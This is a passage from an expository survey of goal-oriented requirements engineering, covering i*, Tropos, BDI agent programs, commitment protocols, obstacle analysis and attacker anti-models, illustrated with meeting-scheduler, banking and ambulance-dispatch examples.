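| Partly denied | Partly denied | Partly denied | Partly satisfied | Partly satisfied |
| Denied | Denied | Partly denied | Partly satisfied | Partly satisfied |

The bottom right cell is "partly satisfied" because removing something that would have ruined a softgoal is not enough to achieve the softgoal. The rules for the other links are simpler. A task gets the worst label among the things it needs, a goal gets the best label among its alternatives, and a dependum's label passes unchanged from dependee to depender.

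The first case is the design without the program, with each of Yu's plus signs read as "help" and each minus sign as "hurt". If everyone does their part, the task of scheduling by hand is satisfied. The goal that the meeting be scheduled is then satisfied too, because the task is a means to it. But the task hurts two of the initiator's softgoals, that scheduling be quick and that it take little effort, so both become partly denied.

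The reasoning takes one more step for the participants, who in Yu's model care about the quality of the proposed date and their own effort. He notes that a program is a less rich medium than conversation, which affects the quality of the date, and less user-friendly, which affects the effort. If talking to the initiator helps both richness of medium and user-friendliness, both are partly satisfied. Each then helps the softgoal it affects, so the quality of the date and low effort are partly satisfied too.

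The alternative is to let the program do the scheduling. If the participants enter their dates, the program's task is satisfied, the dependum passes that label to the initiator, and her goal is again satisfied. Handing over the work helps her two softgoals, so both are now partly satisfied. For the participants, using the program hurts the richness of the medium and user-friendliness, so both become partly denied. A "help" link from a partly denied source gives partly denied, so the quality of the date and low effort also end up partly denied.

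| Softgoal | By hand | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator: quick | Partly denied | Partly satisfied |
| Initiator: low effort | Partly denied | Partly satisfied |
| Participant: good date | Partly satisfied | Partly denied |
| Participant: low effort | Partly satisfied | Partly denied |

Both designs get the meeting scheduled, but the initiator has reason to prefer the program and the participants have reason to prefer the telephone. The participants' preference may matter a good deal, because the program is useless if they ignore it.

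The same rules apply if the participants' task of entering dates is denied. The program's task needs those dates, so it is denied too. The dependum is then denied, and so is the initiator's task of letting the program do the work, which relies on it. Her goal can still be satisfied, but only if she goes back to scheduling by hand, because a goal takes the label of its best alternative. Her softgoals are not satisfied even then. "Quick", for example, receives one partly denied label from the abandoned program and another from the manual work.

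Those two labels agree, but labels often conflict. Suppose the program also spares participants some telephone calls, so that their low-effort softgoal receives one "partly satisfied" label and one "partly denied" label. The table doesn't show which label should take priority, so someone has to ask the participants.

A more serious limitation is that the labels record direction and, crudely, strength, but not amounts. A program that saves the initiator two hours and takes two minutes from each participant gets the same labels as one that does the reverse. The comparison is good for finding out who would object to a design, but much less good for deciding whether the objection should prevail. Yu would probably accept this, since he leaves the decision to the people affected and uses the analysis to prompt new designs. For example, he suggests letting participants reply by e-mail, which would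 take less effort, or letting a secretary answer for them.

### What a program's goals amount to

An i* diagram uses the same symbols for a program's goals as for a person's. Yu states that an agent may be human or artificial, so we can ask what a modeler claims by drawing a goal inside the scheduler.

The claim is modest by Yu's definitions. The program has an ability if it has a routine with the right purpose. It is vulnerable if the routine would stop working without something that another actor supplies. But Yu takes commitment as a primitive. He states what follows from it but doesn't define it or say how to detect it. The dependency diagram shows only relations between actors. Yu's logic presumes some internal structure behind them, but the modeler needn't know much about it. Even the rationale diagram need not describe how anyone really reasoned, since Yu allows that it may be an "a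 posteriori rationalization" that reflects how the participants now see the process.

Yu writes that every actor has "inherent freedom" and is therefore ultimately unpredictable. This is reasonable for a claims manager but seems too strong for a program whose code anyone can read. He is more cautious in his meeting model, where the program has tasks and the goal of finding a suitable date, but only the people have softgoals and a stake in the outcome.

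The i* project page describes agents as attributing goals, beliefs, abilities and commitments to one another. This is much like Dennett's intentional stance, with the actors taking the stance toward each other, though the bibliography of Yu's thesis includes neither Dennett nor McCarthy. Yu took these notions from AI research, particularly the logic of intention by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. He weakened them because he was describing agents that already existed, while those researchers were specifying agents to build. He took the idea of dependence mostly from studies of organizations. The nearest he comes to philosophy is *Understanding Computers and Cognition* by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, which he lists with two sociological papers as earlier work on commitment.

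He therefore has no equivalent of Bennett's test for when a goal explains something that a mechanism does not. This gap is tolerable when the actors are people, because the modeler can show them the diagram and ask whether it is right. The modeler can't usefully ask the scheduling program, and instead fills in its goals from what its designers intend it to do. In practice, then, these goals are assigned, much as they are in KAOS, even though the surrounding theory is framed in terms of wants and beliefs.

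### Conflicting goals and formal specifications

Yu criticized KAOS and similar methods for working down from goals for the system as a whole. He argued that people in an existing organization seldom agree on such top-level goals. They have competing interests and are renegotiating a process that is already in use, and a new program changes who has to deal with which problem but doesn't remove the problems. A conflict between goals needs to be fixed in a finished specification, but at this earlier stage it is useful information about who wants what.

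He thought the two approaches suited different phases of a project. In *From Organization Models to System Requirements*, Yu, Du Bois and colleagues (1995) tried both on a small invented example, a bank that wants to let customers transfer money by telephone. They used i* to explore the interests involved and ALBERT, a formal language, to specify what each agent must do.

The i* model led the team to telephone banking because customers would find it convenient, and to a PIN code because they also wanted secure transfers. The team then wrote the ALBERT specification, under which a transfer is valid if the code matches the account to be debited. Writing it showed that nothing prevented someone else who knew the code from making a transfer, so the code alone did not establish who was calling.

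No rule about the bank's software could close the gap completely. Yu and colleagues went back to i* and added a softgoal dependency in which the bank relies on customers to keep their codes confidential. This inconveniences customers, who might forget a code they may not write down. A 25-digit code would be harder to guess but even more of a nuisance. The formal language revealed the gap, but i* was better for recording that closing it depended on people who might not cooperate. In KAOS, the customers' secrecy would be an expectation, and the model would not show what customers lose by meeting it.

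The bank is a teaching example, and the thesis's own examples are not much more realistic. Yu acknowledged that the method still needed testing at full scale. In the one independent trial he cited, Lionel Briand and others used the dependency diagram to model a large software maintenance organization. They found it very useful for understanding flaws in the maintenance process and proposed several extensions.

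### Dialects and iStar 2.0

Researchers adapted i* for security, trust, business processes and the design of agent-based software, and many changed the notation. Like Tropos, the Goal-oriented Requirements Language was based on i*. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, adopted the language in 2008 as part of a standard called the User Requirements Notation. The differences between versions of i* soon caused problems, because a link that was valid in one version could be an error in another, and a student who had learned i* from one group's papers could misread another group's diagrams.

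Fabiano Dalpiaz, Xavier Franch and Jennifer Horkoff published the *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* in 2016 to give the community a common core. It keeps actors and dependencies but trims the rest. It retains Yu's agents (particular people or machines) and roles but drops his positions, which are bundles of roles that one agent usually fills. Softgoals become "qualities". Means-ends and decomposition links merge into a single refinement link, which is either AND or inclusive OR, and an element can't have both kinds. Contributions come in the four strengths in the table above. The guide also has a metamodel, a diagram of which elements may connect to which, so a tool can check whether a model is well formed.

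Even a well-formed iStar 2.0 model has no formal semantics. The guide explains in ordinary prose that "help" gives weak evidence for a quality and "break" gives strong evidence against it, but it doesn't say how to combine conflicting evidence, so two tools could accept the same meeting model and label the participants' effort differently. The core omits Yu's distinction between open, committed and critical dependencies, as well as his logical rules about commitment. The guide treats actors as autonomous and pursuing goals, but it gives no condition that a person or program must meet before a modeler may attribute a goal to it.

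## Tropos, goal-directed programs and the commitment critique (2000–2012)

An i* model can show that a meeting initiator depends on a scheduling program, but not how to write the program. Programmers would typically turn the model's goals into classes and procedures, which don't represent goals explicitly. In April 2000, researchers in Toronto, Trento and elsewhere launched the Tropos project to carry the actors and goals of i* through to the code.

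In a 2006 keynote, John Mylopoulos described Tropos as reversing a pattern in software engineering. Structured programming had come before structured analysis, and object-oriented programming before object-oriented design, so programming concepts had shaped how people thought about requirements. Tropos would instead use requirements concepts to shape the program.

The standard account is *Tropos* (2004), by Bresciani, Perini and colleagues. It deals with programs made up of software agents, which programmers already described in terms of goals and plans. An engineer who designed such a program in UML, the usual object-oriented notation, had to translate the stakeholders' goals into classes and methods and then reintroduce goals when coding. Using the same few concepts throughout would avoid both steps.

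### One goal in five phases

Tropos has five phases. The table follows one goal from the meeting scheduler, that of collecting the participants' timetables.

| Phase | What the engineers do | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Early requirements | Model the people and organizations involved, without the new program. | The initiator wants the timetables so that she can schedule a meeting. |
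| Late requirements | Add the planned system as one more actor. | She depends on the scheduler to collect the timetables, and it depends on the participants to supply them. |
| Architectural design | Divide the system into smaller actors and list the capabilities they need. | A "collector" takes over the goal. It must be able to send requests and receive replies. |
| Detailed design | Specify events, plans and messages. | A new meeting triggers a plan to read the participants' calendars or a plan to write to them. |
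| Implementation | Write the program in a language for software agents. | The collector's code contains the goal, a condition for ending it and the two plans. |

The early phase is mostly i*. Bresciani and colleagues insist that the stakeholders, not the design team, decide which goals each actor has. In the second phase, the stakeholders' wishes also affect how much the program does. In *A Short Graduate-Level Course on Requirements Engineering (RE)*, Mylopoulos (2019) imagines a university department's meeting scheduler whose users want an administrator to choose each meeting time. The system then has to collect the timetables, display them to the administrator and record her decision. The department head wants "good meetings", which the engineers turn into a target of more than 70% participation in 80% of meetings.

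Engineers use the same procedure throughout. They can break each goal into subgoals, give the actor a plan for achieving it, delegate it to another actor, create a new actor for it, or mark it as one that nobody will achieve. A delegated goal becomes a top-level goal of the actor that receives it, and the engineers analyze it again from that actor's point of view. They finish when they have dealt with every goal to the stakeholders' satisfaction. All of this happens at design time, so when a Tropos model shows the scheduler delegating a goal to its collector, an engineer made that decision.

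The actors in the architecture need not correspond one to one with the agents in the finished program. Bresciani and colleagues illustrate the method with a website for cultural information that they worked on for the government of Trentino, in northern Italy. For searches by subject area, they list 28 capabilities belonging to seven actors and assign them to eight types of software agent. One type, the query handler, gets capabilities from three actors. They say this assignment is not unique and depends on the designer.

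They also limit the method's scope. Traditional methods may be better suited to a compiler or an embedded controller, which operates in a purely technical environment with no identifiable stakeholders. In 2004, Tropos was unsuitable for agents that had to negotiate or needed advanced reasoning about their plans and goals.

### Programs that store their goals

Tropos was aimed at programs with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions play a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot fill. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) give an engineering reason for separating intentions from beliefs and desires, using the example of a program that decides the order in which aircraft land.

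Such a program needs information about the wind, the runways and the aircraft, which Rao and Georgeff call its beliefs. It also needs objectives, or desires, such as landing a certain flight at 19:00. But the wind can change while the program is calculating. If it recalculated the landing order after every change, it might never have time to act on it, but if it never recalculated, it might stick to an order that had become impossible. It therefore has to store its chosen course of action as intentions, which it keeps to for a while and reconsiders only when there is good reason.

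In this usage, a belief is stored information that may be wrong, such as a variable or a database entry. Rao and Georgeff also developed a logic of belief, desire and intention, but a program that proved theorems in it before acting might take too long to react. Rao (1996) observes that builders of working systems had tended to treat the three attitudes as data structures rather than logical operators.

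Rao and Georgeff point out that a system can meet a specification written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without containing a separate data structure for each. They chose to include the data structures because they expected this to make the program easier to build, maintain and verify, and to help it communicate with people and other programs.

Programmers also write a plan library. Each plan has a trigger, which is the kind of event or goal it responds to, a context condition that must be true according to the stored beliefs, and a body of steps. An interpreter then runs a loop, which de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, describe in roughly these steps:

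1. Collect new events, such as an incoming message or a subgoal from a plan already under way.
2. Update the beliefs.
3. For each event, find the plans whose trigger and context condition fit, and adopt one as an intention or as part of an existing intention.
4. Carry out the next step of an intention, which may be an action or a new subgoal.

In Rao and Georgeff's version, the loop ends by dropping goals that the program has achieved and those that have become impossible.

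Suppose a request for a meeting gives the scheduler the goal of having everyone's timetable. Its library contains one plan for reading shared calendars and another for writing to the participants. Its beliefs include an entry that everyone shares a calendar, so the interpreter adopts the first plan. If the calendar server then fails, the interpreter in many BDI languages looks for another plan for the same goal, and the scheduler writes to the participants. The interpreter drops the goal once the scheduler's beliefs include a timetable for each participant. If both plans fail, it looks for another plan for the parent goal, scheduling the meeting.

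The scheduler in this example has what de Silva and colleagues call a declarative goal, a state that the program is to bring about. Many BDI languages have only procedural goals, which are commitments to carry out some procedure. If the participants all sent their timetables before anyone asked, a scheduler with a declarative goal would drop the goal, because it would already believe that the target state had been reached, while one with a procedural goal would still ask for them.

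The programmers also decide how readily the program gives up an intention. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent accepts new beliefs and may drop an intention because of them, and an "open-minded" agent may also drop one because its desires have changed. In OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, the agent that set the landing order was single-minded. Even if the wind changed, it kept to an order until its beliefs indicated that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could not arrive on time.

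OASIS ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft, so the architecture was usable beyond classroom examples. Rao and Georgeff also report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air-combat simulator cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day. These figures come from the system's developers, and rewriting the old code in any higher-level language may have produced part of the improvement.

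### When the modeled goal is part of the program

Bresciani and colleagues implemented their website in JACK, a BDI language built on Java. They matched the agents, capabilities, beliefs, events and plans of the detailed design to JACK constructs of the same names, but this mapping did not include goals. In the code they print, an event such as the arrival of search results triggers a plan, and no separate statement specifies what state the plan should bring about. A reader would have to infer the goal from the plans or look it up in the model.

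Later tools kept the goal itself in the generated program. In *A design framework for generating BDI-agents from goal models*, Penserini, Perini and colleagues (2007) automatically generated fragments of a BDI program from a Tropos model. In *Automated Mapping from Goal Models to Self-Adaptive Systems*, Morandini, Penserini and Perini presented t2x, a tool that does this for Jadex, a BDI platform on which a programmer can define a goal explicitly. The last column of the table applies their mapping to the meeting scheduler.

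| In the goal model | In the Jadex program | In the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Agent, with a file defining its beliefs, goals and plans | The collector |
| Goal | Goal definition in that file | Have everyone's timetable |
| Condition for achieving the goal | True-or-false formula about the stored beliefs | There is a timetable for every participant |
| Plan that is a means to a goal | Plan definition, with a Java file for its steps | Read the calendars, or write to the participants |
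| Thing in the environment | Entry in the beliefs, with a Java class | A participant's calendar |

Their example is a cleaning robot. Its goal of emptying a full dustbox is defined with a target condition, that the dustbox is empty, and Jadex keeps triggering plans for the goal until this condition is true. In the definition, this goal also inhibits the goal of cleaning the floor. The tool generates these definitions from the diagram, but programmers still have to write the steps of each plan in Java.

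In a program like this, the modeled goal helps cause the behavior. If an engineer deletes the goal's definition, the robot no longer goes to empty its dustbox, and if she changes the target condition, it stops at a different point. In KAOS, by contrast, engineers can reassign a goal without changing anything inside the component. The connection between goal and program is also closer than the likely resemblance McCarthy relied on, because the designer's goal and a structure in the program are the same by construction.

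The goal "Have everyone's timetable" therefore both specifies what the collector should do and correctly explains why it is writing to people this morning. An engineer who doubts the explanation can stop the program and look at its current goals, so she doesn't need Dennett's intentional stance to infer them from its behavior.

The coincidence has limits even in a hand-written program. The target condition is about the program's beliefs, while the initiator cares about people's actual plans. If a timetable is out of date, the interpreter drops the goal as achieved although the initiator doesn't have what she wanted. This is the accuracy problem from KAOS, and storing the goal inside the program doesn't solve it. A goal's definition also doesn't guarantee that the plans will serve it. A programmer could attach a plan that deletes the calendars, and the stored goal would then explain why the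 plan ran but not what it did. A procedural goal provides even less information, since the program may contain no target condition, only a name that matches a trigger.

All of this also requires someone to have written the goal down. According to de Silva and colleagues, earlier attempts to add machine learning to BDI programs focused on learning the context conditions of plans. Such a program learns when to use a plan, but people still supply the goal.

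### What an outsider can check

Some of the languages that software agents used to send one another messages defined a message's meaning by the sender's mental state. In Arcol, a language from France Télécom, one agent could inform another that it was raining only if the first believed this and could establish that the second did not. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected to this approach in 1998 because an engineer can inspect the goals of her own program but usually not those of a program that belongs to another company.

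Singh objected that nobody could test whether an agent followed such a rule. Many programs have no data structure for beliefs. Even if two programs had one with identical contents, the rest of their code could make them act so differently that an observer couldn't tell whether they believed the same thing. He acknowledged the appeal of the intentional stance, but thought it gave no way to determine the unique beliefs of an arbitrary agent. An agent would therefore count as following the rule because its designer said so. Singh wanted the meaning of a message to depend on public conventions instead. For example, a bidder who raises his hand at an auction owes the price of the painting, whatever he privately intended.

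In *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, Chopra and Singh (2012) extend this argument to requirements methods. They consider systems in which independent people and organizations, which they call principals, deal with one another through software and may join or leave as they please. Their main example is American health care, whose principals include hospitals, physicians, insurers and patients. An insurer wants to keep its costs down, while a hospital wants to increase its revenue, and each runs its own computers according to policies it needn't disclose.

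Chopra and Singh argue that KAOS, i* and Tropos all lead engineers to design a single machine for such a system. A Tropos model of health care would include one system actor, with whatever consistent set of goals the engineers could get from all the parties. A KAOS model might have many agents spread over many computers, but Chopra and Singh still count them as one machine because one design team would have assigned all their goals. They object that no such team has authority over the insurer and the hospital, and that neither has to accept the goals the team assigns it.

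They also object that these methods don't establish who is accountable to whom. In Yu's meeting model, the initiator depends on a participant to attend, but he may never have agreed to come, so he doesn't necessarily owe her his attendance. The scheduler can't be held to account either, because it isn't a person or an organization. Chopra and Singh make a similar point about online auctions. If a buyer persuades eBay to give her more time to pay, the seller has no recourse within eBay's system, although he is the one waiting for the money.

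Their third complaint is that the methods describe the internal workings of parties that should be treated as black boxes. This is fair for i*, where modeling a dependency means assuming that one actor wants something and another intends to deliver it. Tropos is partly defensible because the stakeholders state their own goals. But a hospital that joins the system five years later was not consulted, and it may have private aims that nobody modeled. The complaint is less convincing for KAOS. Chopra and Singh argue that a KAOS agent's responsibilities determine its implementation, but these responsibilities concern only what the agent monitors and controls, so many different programs can meet them. The main problem with applying KAOS to a hospital is that somebody else assigns the hospital's responsibilities.

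### Making an appointment with commitments

Chopra and Singh propose that engineers specify a protocol instead of a machine. A protocol sets out the roles that parties can take, the messages they can send and what each message commits them to. They write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

In a commitment, the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. Parties can create, release, cancel, delegate or assign a commitment. A party acquires a commitment only through its own messages, directly or indirectly.

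Their worked example is an appointment between a physician, Alessia, and her patient, Bianca. Alessia is already committed to sending Bianca a list of free times on request, perhaps since Bianca registered with her. In the table below, ⊤ stands for a condition that is always true, so a commitment with ⊤ as its antecedent is unconditional.

| Event | Commitments now in force |
|---|---|
| Before any message | C(Alessia, Bianca, Bianca asks for an appointment, Alessia sends her free times) |
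| Bianca asks for an appointment. | C(Alessia, Bianca, ⊤, Alessia sends her free times) |
| Alessia offers 14:00 and 16:00. | C(Alessia, Bianca, Bianca commits to one of these times, Alessia commits to the same time) |
| Bianca chooses 14:00. | C(Bianca, Alessia, ⊤, Bianca shows up at 14:00) and C(Alessia, Bianca, ⊤, Alessia commits to 14:00) |
| Alessia confirms. | C(Bianca, Alessia, ⊤, Bianca shows up at 14:00) and C(Alessia, Bianca, ⊤, Alessia shows up at 14:00) |

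Alessia's offer obliges her to commit to showing up at 14:00 if Bianca commits to the same, but it does not yet oblige her to show up. Once Bianca has chosen, Bianca is bound to show up, while Alessia is bound only to confirm. When Alessia confirms, she fulfills that commitment and creates a new one to show up, so each is then committed to the other to be there at 14:00.

Neither role has the goal of making an appointment. Alessia could use a BDI program, a receptionist or a paper diary, and the same messages would create the same commitments. If Bianca is in the waiting room at 14:00 and Alessia isn't there, Bianca can tell that Alessia has broken a commitment without knowing anything about her software or state of mind.

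The protocol is partial, as Chopra and Singh say, because it has no messages for canceling or rescheduling. It also sets no deadline for the confirmation, the same problem of unbounded achievement that arises in KAOS. Engineers can put a time limit in the commitment, as when an insurer is expected to refund a mistaken payment within 30 days.

### Why anyone would keep a commitment

A record of commitments doesn't explain why Bianca wants to see a physician, or why Alessia would offer her 14:00 rather than next Tuesday. It also doesn't help much in predicting whether they will turn up. Alessia can break her commitment and accept the consequences, and whether she does depends on what else she wants. Anyone designing the protocol therefore needs to consider the participants' goals. If physicians gain by taking on more patients than they can see, a protocol that lets them cancel without penalty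 will lead to many permitted cancellations.

Goals are useful for answering such questions, and Chopra and Singh accept that the two approaches are complementary. They would use commitments to specify what happens between the parties, and goals to design each person's or organization's own software. They also say i* and Tropos can help design a machine for a cooperative setting, where the parties' autonomy isn't an issue. The meeting scheduler of a single department may well be such a case.

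Chopra and Singh cite work from 2009 and 2010 that began to combine the two approaches, replacing the dependencies in Tropos-like models with commitments and removing the system actor. Mylopoulos and Paolo Giorgini, who helped develop Tropos, were among the researchers. In these models, a role such as "physician" has no goals, only the commitments that come with its messages. The goals belong to whoever might take on the role. A physician can compare her own goals with the role's commitments to decide whether to join, and her programmers can work out which goals their software needs to keep those commitments.

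Each approach lets engineers verify something different, and requires access to different things.

| What the engineers write | What they can verify | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Tropos goal model | Whether the delegated goals would together achieve the stakeholders' goals | The model |
| KAOS requirement | Whether a component's behavior satisfies the formula | The component's inputs and outputs |
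| BDI program with explicit goals | Which stored goal and beliefs led to an action | The code and the running program |
| Commitment protocol | Whether each party has kept its commitments | The messages and the events they refer to |

For the first row, Mylopoulos's talk describes software that searches for a way to fulfill the top-level goals, or explores other ways of delegating them. This check assumes that every actor delivers what is specified in the model. Someone who controls all the actors can ensure this by building them properly, but the designer of an open system has to rely on other people's reasons for cooperating.

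The approaches also suit different requirements. Chopra and Singh give the example that a meeting should have a date within three hours of the request. This is a reasonable requirement for a scheduling program, because its designers can build it to meet the deadline. A protocol only defines what messages mean and can't schedule anything, so the initiator would have to get the participants to commit to the deadline. But a protocol can reasonably be required to let each party observe whether the others are complying, which a program's list of its own goals, even if accurate, doesn't let them do.

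## Obstacles, attackers and monitoring at run time (1998–2015)

The KAOS refinement of the meeting goal works only if every agent does its part, and even then a late change of plans can keep someone away. Early goal-oriented methods gave engineers little help with such failures. Researchers later added ways to predict failures, model the people who might cause them on purpose, estimate how often they happen, and detect them in a running system.

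### Finding obstacles

Colin Potts introduced the term "obstacle" in 1995 for a condition that may prevent a goal from being achieved. He looked for obstacles informally, by working through scenarios. In 2000, van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, defined the term formally and derived obstacles from the goals themselves. If D stands for the domain properties, a condition O is an obstacle to a goal G when:

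O, D ⊨ ¬G

O, D ⊭ false

The first line means that if O occurs, the goal fails. The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail", so the second line means that O is consistent with the domain properties and could happen. Suppose an alarm should sound whenever a device is running and its pressure is too low. The goal would fail if the alarm stayed silent while the device was both running and starting up. But if the device can't be in both modes at once, engineers don't need to guard against this.

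Engineers find obstacles by negating the goal and working backward, a procedure called regression. In the meeting scheduler, people should attend meetings that they know about and can make:

Invited ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ⇒ ◇ Attends

The negation is that at some time all three conditions hold but the person never attends:

◇ (Invited ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ∧ □ ¬Attends)

The engineer then looks for something that must be true for anyone to attend. One such domain property is that people attend only if the meeting takes place and is convenient for them:

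Attends ⇒ Held ∧ Convenient

It follows that if a meeting is not held or not convenient, the person doesn't attend. The engineer can therefore replace ¬Attends with this more specific condition, where ∨ means "or":

◇ (Invited ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ∧ □ (¬Held ∨ ¬Convenient))

This obstacle can arise in two ways: the initiator postpones the meeting indefinitely, or a date that suited someone when she heard about it no longer suits her on the day. The second is the change of plans that spoiled the KAOS proof. Other domain properties give other obstacles. For example, people attend only if they have the right date in mind, so a participant's mistaken belief about the date is an obstacle too.

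A set of obstacles is complete if the goal is sure to hold when none of them occurs:

¬O₁, ..., ¬Oₙ, D ⊨ G

Whether a set of obstacles is complete depends on what the engineers know about the domain. In the example of the aircraft that should brake when its wheels turn, the assumption is that the wheels turn whenever the plane moves along the runway. This assumption has three obstacles: the wheels are not out, they are blocked, or the plane is aquaplaning. The set is complete only if D also includes the statement that the wheels always turn when none of these three problems is present. If there is a fourth cause that nobody has thought of, this statement is false and the proof does not show that the set is complete.

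Van Lamsweerde and Letier provide rules of thumb for engineers who would rather not use logic. For example, if an agent has to monitor something, the information may be missing, late, out of date or wrong, or the agent may confuse two dates or two units of measurement. These rules are easier to apply but don't guarantee that the obstacles found are correct or complete. For the meeting scheduler, the formal techniques produced all 17 obstacles that Potts had found informally, plus a dozen more.

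### Deciding what to do about them

The table gives the main ways to resolve an obstacle. Most of the examples come from the meeting scheduler.

| Strategy | Obstacle | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the goal | Participants don't keep their electronic calendars up to date. | Ask them for their constraints instead. |
| Substitute the agent | A participant doesn't answer requests. | Make the participant's secretary responsible for answering. |
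| Prevent the obstacle | A participant forgets the meeting. | Have the program send reminders. |
| Weaken the goal | A participant learns the date too late. | Expect attendance only from people who were told at least N days ahead. |
| Change the domain | The location is inconvenient. | Allow people to join by video. |
| Reduce the obstacle | Library users return books late. | Fine them. |
| Restore the goal | A reviewer loses a paper sent for review. | Send it again. |
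| Mitigate the effects | Something comes up at the last minute. | Have the participant send an apology, so that everyone either attends or is excused. |
| Tolerate the obstacle | The consequences are minor. | Do nothing. |

Several of these responses give a job to a different agent or change how the work is divided between people and software. This is the main reason to look for obstacles so early, because a programmer who handles an error in finished software usually has to accept the existing division of work.

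A resolution can also make other goals more demanding. If the engineers expect attendance only from people who had N days' notice, the program's goal of informing people becomes a goal of informing them N days ahead. New goals can have obstacles too, so the engineers repeat the analysis until they consider the remaining obstacles acceptable. Van Lamsweerde and Letier leave that judgment, and the choice between strategies, to a separate analysis of risks and costs.

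Their main case study is the London Ambulance Service, whose computerized dispatch system failed twice, in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the report of the official inquiry, derived obstacles to the goals assigned to individual agents, and compared these with what had gone wrong. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred. For example, crews had taken different vehicles from the ones the software allocated, and had failed to press their status buttons or pressed them in the wrong order. Radio congestion and blackspots had also blocked messages.

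The obstacle of crews taking the wrong vehicle could be resolved in very different ways. The crew could report the change to a radio operator, who would update the record. A person or device at the station could stop an ambulance from leaving without an order. The printed order could omit the incident's location, so that only the terminal in the allocated ambulance showed it, but this would be risky if terminals tended to break down. The service could also let crews choose their own vehicles, or use rewards and penalties to change their habits.

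The case study tests the method in hindsight. Van Lamsweerde and Letier already knew about the failures and took the goals from a report about them. Most of the obstacles they list did not occur in 1992, so engineers using the method beforehand would have had to decide which of these many possibilities were worth preventing. The study shows that the method can represent the failures and generate them from fairly ordinary goals, but not that engineers working before the failures would have acted on the right obstacles.

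### Attackers as agents with goals

Obstacle analysis works less well when someone causes the failure on purpose, because the engineers have no model of what that person wants or can do. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of collision-avoidance software for air traffic control. An analyst thinking about accidents might overlook that several planes could crash into neighboring buildings at almost the same time, or consider it extremely unlikely. The analyst could judge this very differently if the model included terrorists who wanted to damage symbols of economic power.

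To handle such cases, van Lamsweerde's *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (2004) has engineers build a second model alongside the model of the system. In this "anti-model", attackers are agents with their own goals, called anti-goals. The paper's main example is a banking website.

The engineers start with one of their own goals, in this case that nobody except an account's owner, proxy or manager should know both its number and its PIN. Negating this goal gives the first anti-goal, that an unauthorized person knows both. They then ask who could benefit, which might be a thief, a hacker or the bank's own quality assurance team, and why each would want this. A thief would want the number and PIN as a means of payment, and a means of payment to steal money from accounts. These higher anti-goals are useful because there may be other ways to achieve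 them, and so other attacks to consider.

Next, the engineers break down each anti-goal by asking how the thief could achieve it. They stop when every remaining condition is either something the thief can bring about, called an anti-requirement, or a weakness in the software, called a vulnerability. This is the KAOS test of realizability applied to an attacker.

The thief could find a matching account number and PIN by picking an account number and trying different PINs, or by picking a PIN and trying different account numbers. Banks usually prevent the first by limiting the number of attempts, for example to three. But a limit on each account wouldn't stop the second, since the thief needs to try each account only once. Researchers had already reported a real attack of this kind. The engineers therefore add two new security goals, one to block each kind of search. They could also resolve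 threats by preventing the attacker from observing a vulnerability or from controlling something he needs.

The thief differs from every other KAOS agent in the model because the engineers can't give him a duty. They can assign a goal to the scheduler, and they can at least ask participants to turn up. They infer the thief's goals from what someone in his position would have reason to want, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but they do this before anyone has attacked, so they have no behavior to explain. They get his goals by negating their own and supplying a motive, and the model provides no evidence that anyone has those goals.

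This lack of evidence is only a limited problem, because the engineers mainly need to find the vulnerabilities. If the website lets visitors test one PIN against a million accounts, the weakness exists whatever a visitor's motive. The engineers can check a suspected vulnerability by examining the software, without knowing what any attacker wants. But a wrong guess about motives can still lead them to overlook an attack or misjudge how likely it is.

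When van Lamsweerde published the method, he and his colleagues had tried it in four case studies, while the ordinary KAOS method had been used in more than 25 industrial projects. One case study covered order tracking at a large CD seller. The anti-model showed that anyone who guessed an order number could see a customer's confidential order information, and that order numbers appeared in the page's web address. As in the banking example, these findings matched weaknesses already known from reported attacks, so the evidence is again partly hindsight. In another case study, of a shop with a separate payment service, the engineers found it useful to start from an ordinary business goal instead of a security goal. They negated it to get the anti-goal "the item is sent but not paid", and found an attack in which someone intercepts and misuses the messages between the parties.

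In van Lamsweerde's method, each countermeasure is a new goal that an attacker may have reason to defeat. The method has no general rule for when engineers have added enough countermeasures.

### Goals that hold most of the time

Neither kind of analysis shows how often a goal will fail, and many real goals allow some failures. For example, the British standard required an ambulance to arrive within 14 minutes in 95% of cases. Some methods scored how well a goal was satisfied, so "fast intervention" might be satisfied to degree 0.7. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, object that such a number has no physical meaning. It is hard to test whether the 0.7 was correct, even after the system is in use.

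They instead attach measurable quantities to each goal. For the ambulance goal, the quantity is response time, and engineers try to maximize the proportion of incidents in which it is at most 14 minutes. Response time is the sum of the subgoals' quantities: the time taken to mobilize an ambulance, the expected journey time from where it starts, and any delay on the way. If engineers can estimate how these vary, they can calculate how often the service will meet its target.

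Letier and van Lamsweerde used this method to compare three designs for the ambulance service, with plausible but fictitious estimates. The paper-based system met the 14-minute limit in 84% of cases, one with automated call-taking and allocation in 93%, and one that also automated mobilization in 95%. But if the most automated system had less accurate information about which ambulances were free, and more of its mobilizations failed, its figure fell to 90%, below what the less automated design achieved under the original estimates. The comparison shows which estimates engineers would need to check before choosing a design, though it doesn't predict London's response times.

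Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, use a simpler measure. For a goal of the form "if C, then T", they calculate the proportion of cases with C in which T follows as required. If crews set out in three of the four possible cases where the dispatcher allocates an ambulance, the goal "if an ambulance is allocated, its crew sets out" has a probability of 0.75. Leaving out cases without C prevents a goal from getting a high probability just because C rarely occurs.

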